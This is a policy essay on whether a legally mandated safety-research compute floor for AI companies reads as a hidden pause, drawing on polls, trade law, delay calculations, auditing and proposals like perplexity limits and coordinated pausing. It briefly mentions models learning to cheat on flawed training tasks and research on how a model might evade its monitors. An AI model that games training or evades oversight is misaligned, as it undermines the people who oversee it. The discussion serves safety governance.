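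Americans are much less keen on stopping AI development than on slowing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reports that very few wanted to halt AI completely, because most thought the United States had to develop it, and faster than China. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys the public about business, asked about possible problems with a pause in AI development. Forty percent said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem, and 35 percent said the same about getting international companies to cooperate. Opponents of a minimum spending rule would therefore turn more voters against it by calling it a pause than by calling it a slowdown.

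### How much does the wording change the answer?

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies AI risk and polls voters about it, asked 1,007 likely voters from online panels eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support ranged from 59 percent for national security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. The questions described different policies, so the 19-point spread reflects both wording and substance. A proper framing experiment would describe one policy in different words to randomly chosen groups.

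The institute's questions about a ban show how much depends on the alternative:

| Pair of options | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

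When the alternative was no regulation, the AI ban would last only until research proved the systems safe. Voters preferred this ban, which is effectively a pause, by more than three to one. Convincing them that a spending floor is a disguised pause therefore may not turn them against it if the only alternative is no regulation. The same accusation could destroy support for the floor if a milder rule is available, as one nearly always is in Washington. Congress is considering testing and disclosure, and the White House already has its voluntary accord.

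The institute also found that 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is a ban phrased as a condition. The 82 percent and the 21 percent aren't directly comparable, because the first question was about AI smarter than humans and the second about AI more powerful than today's, and because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when offered no alternative. Even so, the difference gives supporters of strict rules good reason to call them safety conditions and opponents good reason to call them bans.

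An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested an argument instead of a label. It asked people what kind of AI policy they preferred, then asked again after suggesting that China might become the world leader in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed the poll's purpose. Even so, a 14-point shift from a single argument is large, and it supports the impression from Congress that opponents gain more by raising competition with China than by alleging hidden motives.

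### Suspicion of the companies

The closest any of these pollsters came to asking about hidden motives was a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. The survey company Verasight, which paid for it, asked about the regulations that AI companies propose for their own industry. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 43 percent thought the companies designed these regulations mainly to benefit themselves, 9 percent mainly to protect the public, and 15 percent for both reasons equally, while 33 percent weren't sure.

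The 43 percent suspected regulatory capture, and none of the answers mentioned a hidden wish to slow AI. Someone who thinks OpenAI writes soft rules for its own benefit may well want tougher rules.

The survey suggests that many people who distrust the companies' proposals still support safety rules. In the whole sample, 89 percent supported making companies publish their safety test results. Even if the 11 percent who opposed this were all among the 43 percent who distrusted the companies' proposals, the remaining 32 percent would be supporters. So at least 74 percent of the suspicious group wanted mandatory disclosure. By the same arithmetic, at least half of them wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system, which 80 percent of the whole sample supported.

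Verasight asked whether people supported each rule without saying who backed it, so its poll can't show whether support falls when voters learn that Anthropic is behind a proposal, as we would expect if they doubt the messenger. Other polls give some reason to expect a fall. Semafor reports a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies themselves. Navigator Research also found that people most trusted independent experts to regulate AI. On that evidence, Bengio and Hinton are better messengers for a spending floor than Altman or Amodei.

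The September polls offer a rough test of how open admission affects support, because by then Amodei and Altman had both said publicly that AI should slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. More than four times as many people still considered slowing AI good as considered it bad. The companies' admission evidently didn't make a slowdown unpopular, but Reuters and Ipsos reported no earlier answer to the same question, so the admission may have raised or lowered support.

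The share who think AI is moving too fast doesn't help much here either. It was 63 percent in February and 64 percent in September, but the two figures are hard to compare. Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16 percent did, while the three answers about speed account for nearly everybody in the AP-NORC results.

### Voters and officials

The gap between public and official opinion is several years old. In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported an earlier AI Policy Institute poll in which 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". Since then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have moved closer to the public's view, but the president has not.

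In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred a formal review of advanced AI, like the review of new medicines, to a lighter approach by 68 to 20 percent. A few weeks earlier, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that the administration would set up such a system. Kahn reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked Hassett on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Her objection was about favouritism, not speed or hidden motives.

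Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that wide majorities in the districts of the two representatives behind the FRONTIER Act opposed efforts to weaken state AI laws. The group opposes the representatives' plan to override those laws, and few voters anywhere would tell a pollster they want weaker protection against catastrophe.

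Republican opinion matters most, because any bill needs Republican senators. On 22 May 2026, the day after Trump cancelled the signing of his executive order, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. According to Kahn, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block models that pose a national security threat. The institute campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result, and the phrase "national security threat" strongly encourages a yes. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had found similar support in a survey of 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May. In that survey, 77 percent supported testing for national security risks, but the pollsters told respondents that Trump was considering the plan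 and had just asked them about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI.

Neither of these results involved a trade-off with speed, but Gallup did ask about one, and 79 percent of Republicans preferred to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. Republicans may have become less worried during 2026 that AI is moving too fast. Around the end of May, YouGov found that 66 percent of them thought it was, against 71 percent of Democrats. In September, AP-NORC found that about half of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats thought so. Trump spent part of that month attacking calls for a slowdown, so his voters may have followed his lead. The two polls used different samples and questions, which could also explain some of the change.

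Popular support gives officials little reason to act unless voters care enough to punish them. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash in November, and Navigator found that Americans ranked it behind inflation and the economy. Many people also have weakly formed opinions about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people. Gallup (2026) reports that 68 percent now call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, but when Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to answer. A senator who blocks a minimum spending rule would probably lose few votes over it.

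If so, suspicion that supporters want a slowdown hurts them little with voters and more with the officials who decide. But hiding the wish may not help much with officials, because the most hostile of them already assume it. Sacks, for example, reportedly saw the wishes of "doomers" even in a voluntary review scheme. Admitting the wish could still lose supporters the votes of undecided lawmakers who would accept a spending rule but dislike a slowdown, though it might win over a few who respect candour.

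All of these polls sampled the public, so they can't settle how officials react. A direct test would give congressional staff the same description of a 25 percent floor in three versions: one with nothing about motives, one in which a critic claims that its backers want to slow AI, and one in which the backers say so themselves. It would then ask how short of chips safety research is, what percentage they expect the floor to reach in five years, and whether they support it. The first answer would show whether staff doubt the backers' case for the floor, and the second would show whether they fear it will keep rising. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 70 to 65 percent, each group would need about 1,400 people. Detecting a fall to 60 percent would take about 350 in each group. That is roughly 1,050 people in total, the size of an ordinary opinion poll, and it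 would be hard to recruit that many congressional staff.

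## Could a floor be designed so that outsiders can tell it from a hidden pause?

A safety research floor could be designed so that outsiders can partly tell it from a hidden pause. Lawmakers could write it so that anyone can work out how long it would delay capability research and see who may raise it. It is much harder to define safety research in a way that companies can't broaden and officials can't narrow. A later Congress could also change the law.

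Trade law offers a way to judge a rule without knowing its authors' motives. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect health, but not as a "disguised restriction on international trade". Because a country can cite health as a pretext for protecting an industry, WTO judges look mainly at how the rule works. In a case decided in 1998, Canada challenged Australia's ban on uncooked salmon, which Australia said protected against fish diseases. The WTO's appeal judges found that Australia admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk, and had no proper risk assessment to support the ban. They treated these facts as signs of a disguised restriction. Two years later, a WTO panel accepted France's asbestos ban, partly because it covered asbestos from every country, including France. Someone judging a spending floor could likewise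 ask whether it covers every developer that creates the same risk, and whether it burdens them in ways its stated purpose can't explain.

### The size of the floor, and who can change it

A percentage floor means little to a suspicious reader without an estimate of the delay it would cause. A bill could name the longest acceptable delay and derive the floor from it. Suppose Congress accepts 30 days. For a developer that starts at Anthropic's 6 percent and whose compute grows fivefold a year, that allows a floor of about 18 percent. If growth slowed to twofold, the same floor would cause a delay of about 70 days, and Congress would have to cut it to 11 percent to stay within the limit. Someone would need to estimate each company's growth every year, and a company could lower its obligation by understating its growth.

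The reader also has to look for companion rules, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum for customers, which would slow development more than its safety floor would.

Congress could set the percentage itself or leave it to an agency, which could act faster when the danger grows. Amodei wants a regulator that could extend his proposed legal waiting period at its own judgement, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such open-ended power would alarm a critic, whatever the present official intends. As a compromise, Congress could let the agency move the floor within a narrow band, say from 20 to 25 percent, and require a vote for anything higher. At fivefold growth, moving from the bottom of the band to the top would add about 15 days of delay. Congress would also have to fix the definition of safety research, or the agency could get around the band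 by changing the definition.

The forum writer ptd would tie the percentage to the Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid leaving it to officials' discretion. But the floor could then rise because Epoch AI changed which tests it counts.

### Expiry dates and penalties

If a floor has an expiry date, it lapses unless supporters win a majority to keep it, so opponents don't need a majority to remove it. Time limits also appeal to people who dislike AI regulation. *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, which often warns against state over-regulation, would stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years, while requiring large developers to disclose how they manage risks.

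Expiry would also undo most of the delay. Take a one-third floor that lasts three years, for a developer that starts at 10 percent and grows fivefold a year, and suppose that capability depends on all the compute it has ever used for capability research. The developer is 67 days behind when the floor expires, 12 days behind a year later and 2 days behind a year after that, because the research it missed becomes a small part of a fast-growing total. (The delay from a temporary pause would shrink in the same way if the company kept buying chips.)

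An expiry date offers protection only if Congress is willing to let the law lapse. In 2008, Congress put an expiry date on Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, and then renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A company could also meet the floor with short projects that it plans to drop when the rule expires.

The penalty may matter more than the percentage. A company with a $10 billion research budget that falls 10 percentage points short of its safety floor keeps an extra $1 billion for capability research. A $20 million fine would be 2 percent of that, and the company would probably pay it rather than comply. If the penalty is a ban on training until the company complies, the floor becomes a pause for any company that fails an audit. An official who disliked a company could then stop its training by rejecting its accounts.

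A third option is to make the company make up the missing safety compute the following year. The shortfall has to be measured as a percentage of the company's compute, not as a number of chips. If its compute grows fivefold in a year, the chips it owed last year are only a fifth as large a share of its current total, so a company that could make up the shortfall in chips would always wait.

### What counts as safety work?

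Suppose a developer has 100,000 research chips and faces a 25 percent floor on research compute. It uses 6,000 chips for work that does little except make AI safer, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Another 12,000 repair training tasks that teach models to cheat, and 7,000 stop its customer-service product from giving wrong answers. The remaining 75,000 make its models more capable. If the company finds any extra safety chips among those 75,000, and its compute grows fivefold a year, the definition decides everything:

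| What counts as safety | Chips that count | Chips to move | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that makes models more reliable | 25,000 | 0 | None |
| Work against misbehaviour, even if it also improves products | 18,000 | 7,000 | 22 days |
| Only work that does little for capability | 6,000 | 19,000 | 66 days |

Under the broad definition, the company relabels its customer-service work as safety and changes nothing else. A pause advocate would call that safetywashing, with good reason. Under the narrow definition, the delay is three times as long as under the middle one, and an accelerationist can say the drafters must have wanted it.

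The narrow definition can also harm safety. The company could stop repairing the training tasks and fixing the customer-service product, move those 19,000 chips to work that counts toward the floor, and keep all 75,000 chips in capability research. The floor would then cause almost no delay, but the next model would learn to cheat.

The middle definition avoids both problems but depends on the purpose of each project, which the company knows better than anyone else. The AI Futures Project's answer is to count research that the company publishes or compute that it donates, since a company won't want to publish work that gives it an edge. But a published method for repairing training tasks would help every rival build better models. Some useful safety research, such as how a model might evade its monitors, is also risky to publish.

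Giving half credit to mixed work would reduce what a company gains by winning an argument over a label. The company in the example would have 15,500 chips' worth of safety research and need 9,500 more, a delay of 31 days. A rule could also require a company to classify each project before it starts, so that it can't relabel work as safety at the end of the year.

### How could a small floor become a large one?

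The law professor Eugene Volokh studied this kind of fear in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He argued that someone who doesn't mind one decision has reason to oppose it when some identifiable mechanism makes a later decision, which he would hate, more likely. In one of his examples, a gun register doesn't confiscate anything, but the police can use it to find the guns, which makes confiscation easier. Someone who accepts registration but fears confiscation therefore has a reason to oppose the register.

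Several of Volokh's mechanisms could apply to a spending floor:

| Mechanism | How it could raise a floor | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The first step makes the next one cheaper | Inspectors who check a floor could also enforce a pause | Let auditors report only the safety share, and make any other use of their data illegal |
| People ignore small changes | Congress adds 5 points a year | Require each increase to state the total delay since the floor began |
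| People take a law as evidence that its principle is right | Voters get used to government dividing research budgets | An expiry date, which forces supporters to make the case again |
| People prefer a strict law to one that companies ignore | Evidence of cheating leads to a tougher floor | A definition that auditors can apply from the start |
| The first step creates a group with an interest in the next | Nonprofits that depend on donated compute lobby for more | Fix their funding so that it doesn't grow with the floor |

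Small changes are probably the greatest danger. At fivefold annual growth, raising a floor from 25 to 50 percent in five yearly steps would add a delay of 16 to 22 days with each step. No single vote would be very alarming, but the delays would total 92 days.

For the senator who sees an even chance that a 25 percent floor will rise to 50 percent, the expected delay was about 100 days. If an expiry date and a required vote cut that chance to one in ten, the expected delay falls to about 63 days. Whether he believes they would cut it that much depends on what he thinks of future Congresses, since any of them could repeal these safeguards along with the limit.

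Companies could also press for a wider definition. They would lobby every year to have one more kind of product work count as safety, and after enough small concessions a 25 percent floor would require nothing. The law should make it as hard to widen the definition without a vote as to narrow it.

### What could auditors verify?

A company's total computing would be the easiest thing for auditors to check. Purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use show roughly how many chips it has, and the software that assigns work to them can record which team ran each job and for how long. Auditors could then check a sample of those records. Suppose a company claims a 25 percent safety share, and auditors draw 200 of the jobs it labelled as safety at random, with longer jobs proportionally more likely to be picked. If a fifth turn out to be mislabelled, the company's real share is about 20 percent,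 give or take a point and a half. This assumes that the auditors judge each job correctly, which is harder than checking the total.

The closest thing to a trial is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how much of that research concerns safety, but checking a safety share would require similar access. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, reading employee surveys and interviewing about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. A safety share should be easier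 to measure than the speed of progress, because logs record chip time directly.

The public could see much less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. A floor could use the same arrangement, with the auditor publishing the company's safety share and saying whether it had left out anything important. That would satisfy people who trust the auditor, but critics who regard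 every AI safety organisation as part of a campaign to slow AI would need a second auditor of their own choosing.

Staff time is harder to check than compute. Payroll records show who belongs to a safety team but not what those people do all day, and asking them is unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about AI use was weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty giving well-calibrated answers. By the autumn, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if that figure is several times too high, an hour worked by a researcher with many AI agents isn't comparable to an hour worked without them, though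 the agents' work does appear in the compute logs.

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn the purpose of a project from planning meetings and from the people who asked for the chips. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They would depend on the company for access, though, and might come to share its view of what counts as safety. A single evaluator working with several companies would reduce that risk and could apply the same definition of safety to all of them. As a precedent, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

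### Would an open brake be easier to trust?

Some proposals avoid the charge of being a disguised pause by stating when development would have to stop. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction.

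OpenAI published the logarithm of this figure for its models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling.

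Developers would first agree on how to measure progress, where to set the first limit and what they must achieve before going past it, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching that milestone, they would set another limit. Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

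A developer could also obey a perplexity limit while its models got much better, because perplexity measures only pretraining and not the large improvements companies can make afterwards. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Scores are also hard to compare across companies, which use different data and divide text into pieces differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819, only because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had access to OpenAI's test set.

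In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that outsiders or the companies themselves test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models and hold back related research. Everyone resumes after the developers have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Versions of the scheme range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett regard the trigger, a failed test, as one of the main differences from a general moratorium, but they don't say how dangerous a model has to be to fail.

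| | Safety research floor | Perplexity limit | Coordinated pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The law takes effect | A model reaches the limit | A model fails a danger test |
| What must stop | Nothing, unless the floor is near 100 percent | Progress past the limit | Training and release of that model and similar ones |
| When it ends | On expiry or repeal | When monitoring reaches a milestone | When developers meet safety thresholds |
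| Easiest way around it | Relabel capability research | Improve models after pretraining | Run weak tests |

Outsiders can estimate in advance how long a floor would delay development, but they have to guess whether its supporters want more. Supporters of either brake have said they would stop development, but nobody can say for how long. The delay might be zero if no model ever fails a test, or indefinite if researchers never work out how to monitor the models. A critic who mainly fears a long halt should therefore prefer a floor with a firm cap, while one who mainly objects to concealment should prefer a declared brake.

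Companies have made promises like this before. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, described "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model if necessary. By December 2024 three leading companies had published detailed versions. These commitments also need someone to judge whether a model has gained the ability. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who distrusts a company's definition of safety research has as much reason to distrust its judgment about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

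A spending floor and a pause could also work together. Alaga and Schuett say developers should plan in advance how to use the chips that a pause would leave idle. A company that already had a large safety programme could use them there.

### Is it better to admit the slowdown?

No experiment has compared a supporter of AI rules who admits wanting a slowdown with one who denies it. The reaction to Pachocki's essay is weak evidence that openness helps, at least when it requires a sacrifice. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI and added that it had shared more than Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. But both already wanted better tools for slowing AI, so their approval is little evidence of how a suspicious senator would react.

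They were also praising OpenAI for its numbers. Anthropic had called more loudly for a slowdown, yet Mowshowitz and others complained that it hadn't published comparable scores. Mowshowitz thinks disclosure rules around a share sale could explain that until 14 December. He also notes that Anthropic's prospectus says its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This was probably a lawyer's precaution, since the prospectus also mentions a delay. Still, a critic can use it to argue that Anthropic asks more of the industry in its essays than it promises its investors.

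Open calls for a slowdown draw political opposition. According to The Indian Express, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both disagreed with Amodei's call for one. Any company that slows down in public also invites comparison with those that don't. A hostile post reprinted by Freedom Bunker compared Anthropic's delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

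Supporters of a floor could also be open about its effect. If they claim that a one-third floor won't slow anything, a critic can calculate that a developer at 6 percent would lose up to 78 days, and the supporters will look careless or dishonest. They could instead propose the 30-day limit, publish the calculation and let auditors check the result each year. A sponsor who also wants a pause could admit it, and readers could still check the limit. Opponents could then quote the sponsors as saying that their bill would slow American AI by a month, which is about a quarter of the four-month lead over open-weight models that Mozilla estimates. But if the sponsors denied the delay, opponents could still calculate it and make the same criticism.
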